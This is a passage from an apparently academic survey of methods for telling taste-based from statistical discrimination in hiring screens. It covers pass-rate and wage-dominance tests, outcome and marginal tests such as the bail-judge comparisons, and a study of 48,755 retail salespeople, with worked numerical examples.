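So far the firm has seen every worker's signal at no cost. Escudé and colleagues also consider a firm that knows only a worker's group until it pays for an interview. The firm keeps a share of the revenue from the people it hires, and it interviews members of a group only if the revenue it expects to keep exceeds the cost of the interview.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.4, the firm keeps all the revenue, and an interview costs 0.15. Interviewing an A applicant is worth 0.2 on average, and interviewing a B applicant is worth 0.1, so the firm interviews only group A, even though every B applicant would have passed. This result depends on the assumption that the firm cannot hire anyone without interviewing them. A firm that could would hire all of group B and save the cost of the interviews.

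Escudé and colleagues prove that, for any positive cost, exclusion from interviews follows the same pattern as pay. If the signals about B applicants are less informative, every firm that refuses to interview A applicants also refuses B applicants, and some firms refuse only B applicants. Those firms look prejudiced from outside, though they care only about revenue.

The pattern changes if interviews are free, because a firm will then interview any group in which someone might clear the bar. For example, suppose another group has a quarter of its members at 0.2, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 0.8. The signals about group A are more informative, so at some interview costs some firms would interview only A applicants. But the most promising members of both groups are at 0.8, so with free interviews every firm would treat the two groups alike when choosing which groups to interview.

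### What an auditor can take from the theorem

An auditor who independently tested every applicant and found groups A and B equally skilled would know far more than auditors normally do. The auditor could then rule out lower skill as the reason B applicants pass less often, but not the possibility that the employer has different information about them. Testing that possibility would require evidence about the employer's signals.

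Knowing the distribution of skills limits what the signals could be, but only loosely. Bharadwaj, Deb and Renou (2024) explain in *Statistical Discrimination and the Distribution of Wages* that employers' estimates can have any distribution that has the same mean as actual skill and is no more spread out, in the sense that adding accurate information could turn the distribution of estimates into the distribution of skill. In the bell-curve example with a cut-off of 1, nobody would pass a useless test and 15.9% would pass a perfect one. The highest possible pass rate is about 38%, from a test that reveals only whether an applicant is in the top 38%, because the average skill of that group is just above 1. The actual pass rates of 13.2% and 5.7% are well within this range. If 45% of a group passed, the auditor could conclude that the cut-off was below 1 or that the employer's estimates were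 too high.

Inferring skills from pay is easier. Chambers and Echenique show that if two groups differ in skill, there is always some firm at which their average pay differs. Suppose two firms have the same tasks, except that Y workers produce 1 more in every task at one of them. A group's average pay will be higher at that firm by exactly the share of Y workers in the group, however poor the signals are. But this works only if the auditor can see what the same group is paid at suitably different firms.

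Signals may be recoverable from employers' choices, even though they are not recoverable from skills. Lu (2016), in *Random Choice and Private Information*, develops a theory in which an analyst can fully identify a person's private information from how often they choose each option. In the two-skill example, if an auditor could watch an unprejudiced employer apply every cut-off from 0 to 1, group B's pass rate would drop from 100% to zero at 0.5, while group A's would drop from 100% to 50% at 0.2 and to zero at 0.8. The auditor could recover both signal structures completely from these drops. With a single cut-off, the auditor sees only one pass rate for each group.

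No firm in the model applies a taste-based penalty, so the theorem does not prove that auditors cannot detect taste-based discrimination. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2025), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, also assume away taste-based discrimination, although they allow employers to be mistaken about a group's skills.

To show that a penalty cannot be detected from certain records, one has to add one to the model and find an unprejudiced employer who would produce the same records. The bell-curve example, with its penalty of 0.414, does this for a single pair of pass rates.

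## Can selection rates or scores alone separate the two?

An unprejudiced employer could produce almost any pair of pass rates, even if the two groups are equally skilled on average. Deb and Renou (2022), in *Which Wage Distributions Are Consistent with Statistical Discrimination?*, prove that the only exception is when everyone in one group passes and everyone in the other fails. An auditor therefore cannot tell from pass rates alone whether a screen penalizes group B or relies on worse information about it. An auditor can sometimes tell from scores, but only with some prior knowledge of the groups' average skill.

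### Almost any two pass rates will fit

Suppose skill runs from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5 in both group A and group B. An employer passes everyone whose expected skill is above 0.6. Half of the group A applicants pass but only 5% of the group B applicants do, so group B's impact ratio is 0.1.

This could happen without prejudice, simply because the employer knows more about group A. Suppose it estimates skill at 0.8 for half of the A applicants and 0.2 for the other half, but at 0.9 for 5% of the B applicants and 0.479 for the other 95%. Both sets of estimates average 0.5, as they should, and both groups face the same hiring threshold. The two groups could even have identical skills, with half of each at 0 and half at 1.

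Deb and Renou use a similar construction for any two pass rates. They can choose the cut-off freely because an auditor with only pass rates doesn't know where it is. They give the group that passes more often a perfect test and set the cut-off at the average skill. They then place the other group's applicants a little above or below the cut-off, in proportions that match its pass rate. For pass rates of 50% and 5%, the cut-off would be 0.5. Half of group A would be at 1 and half at 0, while 5% of group B would be at 0.69 and 95% at 0.49. The construction fails only if all of group A passes and nobody in group B does, because A's average must then be above the cut-off and B's cannot be, so the two groups can't have the same average skill.

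Economists had already met this problem in paired-résumé studies, in which researchers send employers matched applications from different groups. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, warned that such studies can find discrimination where none exists and disguise it where it does. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, sets out the algebra for bell curves. Applied to the running example, it makes group B's pass rate depend on a single number:

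(t + τ) / σ

A pass rate of 5.7% in group B means that (t + τ)/σ is 1.58, where t is the cut-off, τ is the penalty and σ is the standard deviation of expected skill in group B. Even an auditor who knows that the cut-off is 1 cannot work out the penalty without knowing σ, which depends on how reliable the test is. The penalty is 0.41 if the test's reliability for B is 0.8, 0.22 if it is 0.6, and zero if it is 0.4. If the reliability is 0.25, the employer must be giving B applicants a bonus of 0.21.

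Pass rates from more jobs do not help separate the two if the signals may differ from job to job. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found impact ratios for Black applicants ranging from 0.65 in architecture and engineering to 0.94 in sales. Because pymetrics trains its models on each client's own employees, the models may measure Black applicants' skill well for one job and badly for another. An auditor could then attribute each ratio to how well the models measure skill for that job, without assuming any taste-based penalty.

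Knowing the cut-off would help a little. If average skill is 0.5 and the cut-off is 0.4, an unprejudiced employer with accurate beliefs has to pass at least a sixth of each group. Those who fail have an expected skill of at most 0.4 and those who pass have at most 1, so the average could not reach 0.5 with fewer passes. A pass rate of 5% for group B would point to a higher bar, a mistaken belief or lower average skill. But the auditor would need to know the cut-off in units of skill, and the pymetrics cut-off of 0.5 is a degree of resemblance to current employees.

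### Comparing whole distributions of pay

Wages are more informative than pass-or-reject decisions because employers can set a different wage for each level of expected skill. Using this information requires comparing the groups' whole wage distributions, not just their averages.

Group A's wages *first-order stochastically dominate* group B's if A workers earn at least as much as B workers at every percentile of their group's wages, and more at some. Equivalently, the share of workers earning any given wage or less is never larger in A than in B, and is smaller at some wages. This pattern is common. In American data for 2019 that Deb and Renou cite, Black workers at the 10th percentile of Black wages earned 91% as much as white workers at the same percentile of white wages, and those at the 95th percentile earned 65% as much.

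Bharadwaj and colleagues assume that pay rises with expected skill, though not necessarily linearly, and that employers apply the same pay rule to both groups. They prove that if the groups have equal mean skill, their wage distributions are consistent with statistical discrimination exactly when neither dominates the other.

Dominance cannot occur if the groups have equal mean skills and everyone is paid by the same rule. If A workers earn more at every rank under that rule, they must also have higher expected skill at every rank, and therefore on average. Because an employer's estimates are right on average, A workers' mean skill must be higher too.

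When neither distribution dominates, one can always find a pay rule that makes the means equal. Deb and Renou illustrate this with three wages.

| Hourly wage | Share of group A | Share of group B | Expected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| $15 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| $20 | 1/2 | 7/12 | 1 |

Group A earns $16.67 on average and group B earns $16.25. Group B has more workers at both the bottom and the top, so neither distribution dominates. If the three wages correspond to the expected skills in the last column, both groups have an average expected skill of 11/18, but the first third of a unit of skill adds $5 to pay and the remaining two thirds add only another $5. This pay rule disadvantages group B because its skill estimates are more spread out.

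Under this test, a wage gap of any size is consistent with statistical discrimination if the distributions cross anywhere, and inconsistent with it if they never cross.

Bharadwaj and colleagues treat dominance as evidence of taste-based discrimination, because an employer who used a different pay rule for each group could produce any two wage distributions. Wage distributions without dominance do not rule out prejudice. They are also consistent with an employer who sees everyone's skill perfectly and treats both groups alike, if skill varies more in one group than in the other.

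Further assumptions about pay make the test stricter. In some jobs, each extra unit of skill might add more to pay than the one before. The step from $10 to $15 would then represent more skill than the step from $15 to $20. But the groups in the table can have equal mean skill only if the upper step represents twice as much skill as the lower one. Their wages would therefore count as evidence of taste, even though they fit statistical discrimination when the pay rule is unrestricted.

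### The pay of Black and white men

Researchers can rarely be sure that two groups have exactly the same mean skill, so in their empirical work Bharadwaj and colleagues assume only that group B's mean is at least as high as group A's. Under this assumption, statistical discrimination can explain the wages unless group A's wage distribution dominates group B's.

They applied this version to men aged 30 to 55 in full-time work, using Census Bureau survey data for 2017 to 2021. Within each of 11 occupation groups, they compared Black men's actual pay with an estimate of what those men would have earned if employers had treated them as white men with the same education, age and region. In management, business and finance, and in professional jobs, the estimated pay was significantly higher than actual pay at every quantile. Results for the other occupations were similar.

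This counts as evidence of taste only if Black men were, on average, at least as skilled as white men with the same recorded characteristics. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that they probably were, because people who overcome barriers to education and work tend to be unusually able. They cite evidence of this for women but know of none for Black workers. They therefore also compared Black men who had an associate's degree (usually two years of college) with white men who had only finished high school. The white pay distribution still dominated. It stopped dominating only when the Black men in the comparison had completed college.

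The comparison is persuasive but not conclusive, because it includes only men who already work in the same occupation. White men who reach management or professional jobs without a degree may be exceptionally able, and the extra schooling of Black men in those jobs might not outweigh that ability.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used a second dataset, the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, to compare Black and white men who had earned the same wage in the same occupation two years earlier. An unprejudiced employer who paid two men the same should have expected the same from both, and a prejudiced one would have required more of the Black worker, so the Black workers should have been at least as skilled in either case. After also controlling for a test score, they found that white men's pay was clearly higher in the upper part of the distribution but not significantly different near the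 bottom.

The formal test in these data is weak evidence of dominance. It did not reject the hypothesis that white pay dominated (p = 0.66), but it did reject the reverse (p = 0.03). *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* (Davidson and Duclos, 2008) points out that failing to reject dominance does not establish it, because the sample may be too small to show a crossing. The paper recommends trying to reject the opposite hypothesis, that neither distribution dominates. With continuous data such as wages, however, this is possible only over a limited range, because there are too few observations in the tails to exclude a crossing there. Under the theorem, a single crossing anywhere is enough to make the data fit statistical discrimination.

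Researchers who doubt the assumption about mean skill can instead ask how large a difference in mean skill would explain the wages without prejudice. If one distribution dominates the other and an extra dollar of productivity never adds more than a dollar to pay, that difference is at least the gap in average wages. Among high-school-educated men in professional jobs, the gap between white and Black workers was $11,563 a year. The gap between Black men with an associate's degree and those with only high school was $8,664, so Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that the skill difference would have to be worth more than two years of college. But both figures are minimums, and two years of college could add much more than $8,664 to productivity, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

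The minimum also cannot be converted into a percentage. Without further assumptions about the pay rule, any two wage distributions are consistent with mean skills within 1% of each other. For example, pay might barely respond to skill until productivity is enormous, so that $11,563 would be a tiny fraction of what an average worker produced. The theory allows such a pay rule, though few employers can have one.

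More realistically, pay may also depend on how uncertain the employer is about a worker, as it does for Aigner and Cain's cautious employer. Bharadwaj and colleagues show that in that case every pair of wage distributions fits statistical discrimination, so the test can never rule it out.

### From wages to scores

Deb and Renou mention résumé-screening software only as one signal an employer might use to set pay. Applying their test to the software's own scores extends their work and requires the score to rise with expected skill in the same way for both groups, apart from any penalty the auditor is trying to detect.

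In the running example, the score is expected skill minus any penalty. Group A's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The test gives these results for three versions of group B.

| Reliability of B's test | Penalty | Mean of B's scores | Standard deviation | Do A's scores dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 0 | 0.63 | No, the distributions cross at 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.414 | −0.414 | 0.89 | Yes |
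| 0.4 | 0.206 | −0.206 | 0.63 | No, the distributions cross at −0.70 |

The first two rows have the same pass rates at a cut-off of 1. The test still distinguishes them correctly because only the penalty puts group B behind at every rank.

In the third row, the test misses a penalty that cuts B's pass rate from 5.7% to 2.8% at a cut-off of 1. The test misses it because B's scores are so tightly bunched that fewer B than A applicants score below −0.70 even after the deduction. An auditor who relied on the test would conclude that unequal information could explain the whole difference between the groups.

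Strictly speaking, no penalty, however large, would produce dominance in this case, because two bell curves with different standard deviations always cross. With a penalty of 1, they would cross at about −3.4, and only one A applicant in 15,000 would score below that. The average pymetrics position drew 2,404 applications, so an auditor would probably see no crossing and might report dominance. The auditor would then be right about the penalty, but only because the sample was too small to show the crossing.

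An auditor who knew that the scores, apart from any penalty, were accurate estimates of skill could use the simpler test of comparing the groups' average scores. Two equally skilled groups should have equal averages, however unreliable the skill test is for one of them. Group B's average of −0.206 would reveal the penalty in the third row. The dominance test misses it because it allows for any rising relationship between skill and score, including one that would make the two groups' mean skills equal. But few auditors can be sure that a commercial score is an accurate estimate of skill. The pymetrics score, for example, might be higher for group A at every rank because most of the current employees used to train the model came from group A.

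The auditor also needs the scores of rejected applicants. In the first row of the table, for any score above 0, more A than B applicants score higher. An auditor who saw only the scores of applicants who passed a cut-off of 1 would miss the crossing and could wrongly report a penalty.

Coarse grades cause a similar problem, because each grade covers a range of skill and the auditor cannot see where in that range the applicants are. Some pymetrics clients see applicants as red, yellow or green. Suppose 20% of group A are red, 30% yellow and 50% green, while 50% of group B are red, 30% yellow and 20% green. Group A has clearly better grades, but the groups could still be equally skilled on average. If the cut-offs were 0.3 and 0.4, the red, yellow and green applicants might have expected skills of 0.05, 0.35 and 0.45 in group A and of 0.15, 0.35 and 0.8 in group B, so both groups would average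 0.34. Pass/fail data are the extreme case. The group that passes more often always dominates, so the auditor cannot infer anything from dominance.

Auditors will often want to compare applicants with similar qualifications, such as five years of experience. *Testing Conditional Stochastic Dominance at Target Points* (Bugni, Canay and Kim, 2025) provides a method that uses the applicants in each group whose experience is closest to the chosen value. It also works when many people share the same score. But the test's null hypothesis is that one distribution dominates the other, so it can show that the distributions cross but cannot prove that they don't.

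### What if the groups are not equally skilled?

The results for scores all depend on the groups' mean skill, which auditors cannot learn from selection data. In the second row of the table, the penalty lowered B's scores by 0.414. B's scores would have the same distribution if there were no penalty but B applicants were less skilled, with a mean of −0.414. They would also have that distribution if there were no penalty and the groups were equally skilled, but the employer believed B's mean was about 2.07 lower than it was. Auditors could not separate these three explanations with any number of additional scores, because the distribution is the same under all three.

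Bharadwaj and colleagues count the mistaken belief as taste-based discrimination because they cannot distinguish it from a separate pay rule for group B. Auditors who want to distinguish mistaken beliefs from taste should therefore read dominance as evidence of a penalty or a mistaken belief, and only if they have good reason to accept the assumption about skill.

Escudé and colleagues show that better information about individual workers reduces the influence of false beliefs about their group. In the example, raising the test's reliability from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the effect of the employer's mistaken belief, from 0.414 to 0.207, but leave a fixed penalty unchanged. An auditor would need scores from before and after the improvement to use this difference to tell mistaken beliefs from penalties.

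Equal average skill is also hardest to assume when signals of skill are less reliable for one group than for the other. In the training model that Fang and Moro describe, a less reliable test itself causes B workers to be less skilled. Even if the two groups were equally skilled in the population, the applicants for a particular job might not be.

An auditor can still report how large a difference in skill would be needed for statistical discrimination to explain the scores. If the scores are in units of skill, as in the second row, B applicants would have to be at least 0.414 standard deviations less skilled on average than A applicants. The average B applicant would then be less skilled than about two thirds of A applicants. To judge whether that is plausible, the auditor would need evidence about skill from outside the screen.

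## Does the performance of those hired separate the two?

Job performance is the most obvious evidence about skill from outside the screen, and Becker suggested using it to detect prejudice. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) quotes his reasoning that a prejudiced decision-maker "must act as if he were willing to pay something" to discriminate. Such an employer loses performance by rejecting B applicants who would have done better than some of the A applicants it hires, and performance data should show that loss.

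In Becker's example, a bank that earns more on mortgages to Black borrowers than on those to white borrowers may be approving only unusually safe Black applicants. Economists call this comparison an outcome test. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, note that the test is popular in lending, hiring and policing. In policing, a search succeeds if it turns up contraband, so a low success rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker grounds.

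The outcome test should isolate taste because an unprejudiced employer applies the same cut-off to everyone's expected skill. Marginal applicants are those exactly at the cut-off, whom the employer is indifferent about hiring. If the cut-off is 1 and the employer's estimates are right on average, marginal applicants from both groups will have an average skill of 1, however unreliable the hiring test is for one group. If the employer subtracts a penalty of 0.414 from B applicants' expected skill, the marginal B applicants will average 1.414, which exceeds the other group's average by the size of the penalty.

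Unlike the tests on scores, this one doesn't require the groups to be equally skilled. If B applicants were less skilled on average, fewer of them would reach the cut-off, but those at the cut-off would still average 1.

### Averages and margins

Most employers' records don't show who was marginal, so auditors usually compare the average performance of everyone hired. The table shows this comparison for the running example with a cut-off of 1, assuming that the employer hires everyone who passes and measures their skill perfectly.

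| Group and screen | Pass rate | Average skill at the margin | Average skill of those hired | Variance of skill among those hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reliability 0.8, no penalty | 13.2% | 1 | 1.45 | 0.35 |
| B: reliability 0.4, no penalty | 5.7% | 1 | 1.27 | 0.66 |
| B: reliability 0.8, penalty 0.414 | 5.7% | 1.41 | 1.80 | 0.31 |
| B: reliability 0.4, penalty 0.206 | 2.8% | 1.21 | 1.45 | 0.65 |

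Performance data separate the second and third rows, which selection data could not. B hires average 1.27 if the only problem is a less reliable test and 1.80 if the only problem is a penalty.

But an auditor would normally compare B hires with A hires, who average 1.45. In the second row, this comparison suggests that the employer holds A applicants to a higher standard, although everyone faces the same cut-off. Because the test is more reliable for A applicants, some of them have estimates far above the cut-off, while the estimates for B applicants are bunched just above it. This problem, called inframarginality, arises because most hires are above the cut-off rather than right at it, and how far above can differ by group.

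In the fourth row, the less reliable test lowers B's average and the penalty raises it by the same amount. Hires from both groups average 1.45, so the auditor would find no bias, even though the penalty has halved B's pass rate. With any smaller penalty, the auditor would conclude that the employer was biased against A.

Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which the groups' risks differ. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers have a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of Black drivers, even though they apply the same threshold to both groups.

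They also construct two situations that look identical in the data. In both, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband on 39% of the red drivers they search and 44% of the blue ones. In the first situation, officers search red drivers who have at least a 30% chance of carrying contraband, but require at least a 35% chance for blue drivers. In the second, the threshold for blue drivers is 25% instead, so officers discriminate against blue drivers rather than red ones.

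An unprejudiced employer with a cut-off of 1 could also produce the pass rate and average in the third row of the table. It would do so if, from the information it had, it estimated the skill of 5.7% of B applicants at 1.80 and that of all the others at −0.11. This could happen even if B applicants are as skilled as A applicants, since the best 5.7% of them have an average skill of about 2. Pass rates and average performance therefore distinguish the two pure cases only if the auditor assumes something about how the employer's estimates are distributed, as some more elaborate tests do.

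### Finding the marginal applicants

Knowles, Persico and Todd argued in 2001 that the average success rate of police searches equals the marginal rate. Suppose officers notice that young men in old cars carry contraband more often than other drivers of the same race. They will search these men more, and the men will respond by carrying less, until all the drivers of that race whom officers search are equally likely to be carrying contraband. In this equilibrium, the average success rate is also the marginal one. Simoiu and colleagues cite the criticism that this argument requires drivers to be rational and know exactly how likely officers are to search them.

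The nearest equivalent in hiring would be applicants who acquire whatever the screen rewards. If a certificate guaranteed a job, less able people would obtain it until its holders were no better than marginal applicants. But this would remove all differences in expected skill among those hired only if applicants knew how the screen treats every signal and could imitate the rewarded ones easily enough. In the running example, about one in ten A applicants who pass has an expected skill above 2, twice the cut-off.

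Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, looked for marginal cases by comparing judges. The courts they studied assign bail judges to defendants more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose one judge releases 60% of white defendants and another releases 61%. Because the judges see similar defendants, any extra pretrial misconduct among the second judge's defendants comes from the additional 1%, who are marginal. The same comparison for Black defendants gives the misconduct rate of marginal Black defendants. If marginal white defendants misbehave more often than marginal Black ones, the judges are holding Black defendants to a stricter standard.

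This method requires random assignment and many judges with closely spaced release rates. The judges must also rank defendants in the same order, so that a lenient judge releases everyone a strict judge would release and a few more. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, doubts that judges share a ranking in some settings, because they differ in how well they predict misconduct. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, instead model how judges' information varies. They find both racial bias and statistical discrimination in New York City, and warn that outcome tests miss statistical discrimination.

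A large employer might have something similar if it assigned applicants to interviewers at random. Software that applies one cut-off to everyone provides no such variation, but the employer could create it. Hull describes the ideal as an experiment that makes a decision-maker more or less lenient towards a random set of people. In the fourth row of the table, for example, the employer could lower the cut-off from 1 to 0.9 for a random half of applicants. The extra hires would have an average skill of about 0.95 in group A and 1.15 in group B, which would reveal the penalty.

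An auditor who can see the scores may not need an experiment, because the scores show who was close to the cut-off. *Bias at the Borderline* takes this approach in a 2026 audit of peer review, considering only the papers that reviewers scored closest to the acceptance threshold. Hull points out that when an algorithm's score is known, the marginal test only has to check whether people from both groups who score exactly at the cut-off have the same results.

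But few applicants score close to the cut-off. Suppose a job attracts 2,404 applicants, the average for a pymetrics position, half from each group. In the fourth-row case, about 27 A applicants and 11 B applicants would score between 1 and 1.1. Even if the employer hired them all, the gap of 0.2 in average skill between the two groups would be smaller than its standard error of about 0.25. The auditor could include people with higher scores, but that would bring back the inframarginality problem. Pooling many positions would help if the employer used the same screen for all of them.

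### What a gap at the margin can mean

Suppose an auditor finds that marginal B hires outperform marginal A hires. Hull proves that such a gap rules out accurate statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker ranks people by an accurate prediction and applies the same cut-off to everyone. But the auditor cannot tell from the gap alone whether taste or a mistaken belief caused it. If a false belief lowers the employer's estimate of every B applicant by 0.414, marginal B applicants average 1.414, just as they would with a taste-based penalty of that size.

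The way performance changes down an employer's ranking can sometimes narrow the possible explanations. An employer with accurate estimates hires the best applicants first, so each further hire should be a little worse than the last. If performance improves at some point down the ranking, the employer's estimates are wrong or it is pursuing some other goal. Hull shows that steadily declining performance is consistent with accurate estimates and a penalty, but this doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate. The check would miss a false belief about B's average skill, because such a belief leaves the order of B applicants unchanged.

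An employer's caution can also produce a gap between marginal hires. When performance is a matter of degree, Hull's link between the test and rational decisions assumes that the decision-maker is indifferent to risk, but Aigner and Cain's employer is cautious. With a k of 1, that employer would require an expected skill of 1.2 from A applicants and 1.6 from B applicants, so marginal hires would differ by 0.4 even if the employer had no distaste for group B.

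The absence of a gap does not prove equal treatment either. Hull describes a study by Feigenberg and Miller of traffic stops in Texas. After the researchers controlled for what they could observe about each stop, the typical state trooper seemed to choose drivers to search at random, but searched minority drivers more often. The marginal success rates were equal, so the troopers passed the outcome test. An employer who could not judge skill at all and hired a random 10% of A applicants and a random 5% of B applicants would also pass.

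Canay and colleagues argue that the marginal test can fail even when the auditor knows the marginal outcomes perfectly. Decision-makers often care about things other than the outcome in the data. A bail judge, for example, may accept a higher risk of misconduct from defendants who have jobs and children. The marginal defendants of each race may then differ in these respects, so an unbiased judge has no reason to equalise their misconduct rates.

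The same problem can arise in the running example. Suppose the employer does not penalize group B, but requires an expected skill of 1 from applicants who can start immediately and 1.4 from those who cannot. Half of each group can start immediately, regardless of skill. Late starters make up 35% of marginal applicants in group A but only 23% in group B, because relatively few B applicants have an expected skill as high as 1.4. The average expected skill of marginal applicants is 1.14 in A and 1.09 in B. An auditor would see a slightly higher standard for group A, although the employer applies the same rule to both groups.

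Canay and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can make an unbiased decision-maker look biased, hide real bias or reverse its apparent direction. The test is valid if the cut-off varies only with group membership and other characteristics the auditor can see. Under this condition, marginal misconduct should rise steadily as judges release more people. Canay and colleagues note that it does not appear to do so in the estimates of Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, which casts doubt on whether the condition holds for those judges.

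Hull disagrees partly because he defines bias differently. He counts any departure from ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome as bias, so by his definition the employer who trades skill for an early start is biased. He also imagines a judge who forgets to ask some questions but draws accurate conclusions from the answers to the rest, and applies the same standard to everyone. By Hull's definition this judge is unbiased and the marginal test correctly shows it, but the test is unreliable for this judge under the definition that Canay and colleagues use.

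The objection is serious for an auditor looking for taste-based discrimination, because a performance gap between groups among those who barely passed is evidence of a penalty only if nothing else changes the threshold. Software with one score and one cut-off comes closer to meeting this condition than a judge does, since the auditor can check that only the score decides who passes. But the score must also predict performance equally well for applicants with different backgrounds, and a score that measures resemblance to current employees may not.

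### A study of 48,755 salespeople

In the table above, A hires and fourth-row B hires have the same average skill, but the variance is nearly twice as high among the B hires. An unreliable test lets in more people who turn out to be unskilled. *Discrimination in Hiring* (Benson, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2023) uses both the average and the variance to distinguish explanations for hiring at a large American retailer. The data cover 48,755 new salespeople and the 7,892 managers who hired them at 997 stores between 2009 and 2015.

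The managers were more likely than their colleagues to hire workers of their own race. Hispanic workers made up 20.2% of the people hired by Hispanic managers and 16.1% of those hired by white managers, after adjustment for store, department and month. For Black workers, the figures were 22.0% under Black managers and 18.9% under white managers. Benson and colleagues consider three possible reasons:

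- In taste-based discrimination, managers set a lower bar for applicants of their own race.
- In screening discrimination, a version of Phelps's theory, managers judge applicants of their own race more accurately.
- In complementary production, workers sell more under a manager of their own race, perhaps because that manager trains or supervises them better.

Each theory makes a different prediction about how same-race hires compare with hires of another race.

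| | Share hired | Average productivity | Variance of productivity | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taste-based discrimination | Higher | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Screening discrimination | Higher | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Complementary production | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |

A lower bar lets in more weak workers of the manager's own race, which lowers the average sales of same-race hires and raises the variance. Better screening keeps weak workers out, which raises the average and lowers the variance. Complementary production raises the sales of every worker with a same-race manager and puts more of them far above the bar, so both the average and the variance rise. These predictions assume normal distributions, fairly small differences between groups and managers who hire fewer than half of their applicants.

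Benson and colleagues test whether having a Hispanic manager raises productivity more for Hispanic workers than for white workers. They include white workers because Hispanic managers might be better at managing everyone, so comparing Hispanic workers under Hispanic and white managers would not be enough. They measure productivity as sales per hour relative to a target that headquarters sets without regard to race.

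| Pair of groups | Average productivity of same-race hires, relative to cross-race hires | Variance for same-race hires, as a share of that for cross-race hires |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic | 2.1 points higher | 82% |
| White and Hispanic | 1.4 points higher | 96% |
| White and Black | 0.7 points higher | 98% |

The evidence is clearest for Black and Hispanic managers and workers. The variance was lower for same-race hires in 97% of 10,000 random resamples of the data, which points to screening discrimination. The sales gap was also largest among weak workers. At the 10th percentile, same-race hires sold almost 7% more than cross-race hires, as one would expect if managers were better at spotting poor candidates of their own race.

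For white and Hispanic pairs, the higher average productivity indicates screening discrimination, complementary production or both, but the difference in variance is too small to tell which applies. For white and Black pairs, the results do not favour any theory. Benson and colleagues suggest that all three forces are probably present and cancel out, since managers did favour their own race. But the 90% confidence interval for the difference in average productivity runs from about 0.6 points lower to 1.9 points higher, so the estimates are too imprecise to rule out one force dominating.

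The study does not rule out taste-based discrimination for any pair. The test can identify at most two of the three forces, and a strong screening effect can hide a taste-based one. The test also detects only differences between managers. If managers of every race held Black applicants to the same higher standard, their hires would look alike and the test would not detect the discrimination.

The study's method also assumes that managers of different races had equally skilled applicants to choose from. Benson and colleagues think this is reasonable because regional staff drew up the shortlists, but the researchers had no applicant data to check it. The retailer used an algorithm to score a screening test and recommend whom to interview. The managers saw its recommendations but the researchers did not, so the study cannot show whether the algorithm discriminated. An auditor also could not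 apply the method to a single algorithm, because it requires at least two decision-makers who might treat the groups differently.

### Applicants without a performance record

Rejected applicants have no performance record, so the outcome test compares only people who were hired. When employers interview applicants after the software screens them, the people hired are not a representative sample of everyone who passed the screening.

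Suppose the software is unprejudiced and its cut-off is 1. An interview then reveals the exact skill of everyone who passes, and the employer hires only those above 1. Of the applicants at the software's cut-off, the employer would hire half of those in each group. Those hires would have an average skill of 1.36 in group A and 1.62 in group B. The average is higher for B because the software's estimates are less accurate for that group, so more of its marginal applicants turn out much better or much worse than expected, and the interview removes the worse ones. An auditor would conclude that the software held B applicants to a higher standard, when neither the software nor the interviewer did.

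Real interviews reveal much less, so the distortion would be smaller, and prejudiced interviewers would add a distortion of their own. The employer could avoid both only by hiring some borderline applicants at random, without interviewing them. Few employers would want to do this, and it would still reveal nothing about applicants far below the cut-off.

The records of those hired are also incomplete. About a third of the retailer's new salespeople left within six months, and those who left had sold less than those who stayed. Benson and colleagues gave every worker equal weight, however long they stayed, because counting each month equally would have given too much weight to the more successful workers.

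### Biased measures of performance

The test also depends on an accurate measure of performance. Suppose supervisors rate every B worker 0.414 below their true skill. If the employer also applies a penalty of 0.414 to B applicants in hiring, marginal B hires have a true average of 1.414 but an average rating of 1, the same as marginal A hires. The auditor would find no bias, because the low ratings offset the higher skill required of B applicants. Without the hiring penalty, marginal B hires would have an average rating of 0.586, and the auditor would conclude that the employer favoured them. An employer who trained the screen on the same ratings could build the supervisors' prejudice into it.

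Objective measures such as sales are safer, but prejudice can affect these too. Benson and colleagues describe a study of a French grocery chain by Glover, Pallais and Pariente, in which minority cashiers were on average as productive as others but became less productive under managers whom a psychological test identified as biased. The workers' survey answers suggested that these managers neglected them rather than treating them badly. An auditor who compared cashiers' output under such managers would underestimate the minority cashiers' skill, and so might miss that minority applicants had faced a higher hiring bar.

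Job tenure is easy to measure but can be a particularly misleading sign of performance. Under all three theories in the retail study, managers keep workers of their own race longer. In the taste-based case, a manager who demands more of B applicants also demands more of B employees, and fires them for results he would accept from an A employee. The B employees therefore leave sooner, even though they are more productive on average. An auditor who treated tenure as performance would conclude that the manager had been too generous in hiring them. Workers hired over a higher bar would tend to stay longer only if the employer fired people by a neutral standard, such as a fixed level of sales.

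## Do tests with added assumptions hold up when signals differ in quality?

Even with both pass rates and average performance, an auditor cannot tell a penalty against a group from worse information about it without assuming something about how the employer's estimates are distributed. Statisticians have built tests on assumptions that they consider mild. Most of this work concerns police searches, where a lower cut-off is harsher because officers search the drivers above it. In hiring, a higher cut-off is harsher. The hard case for a hiring screen is still the one Phelps described, in which the employer holds both groups to the same standard but its test is less accurate for one of them.

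### Estimating the cut-offs directly

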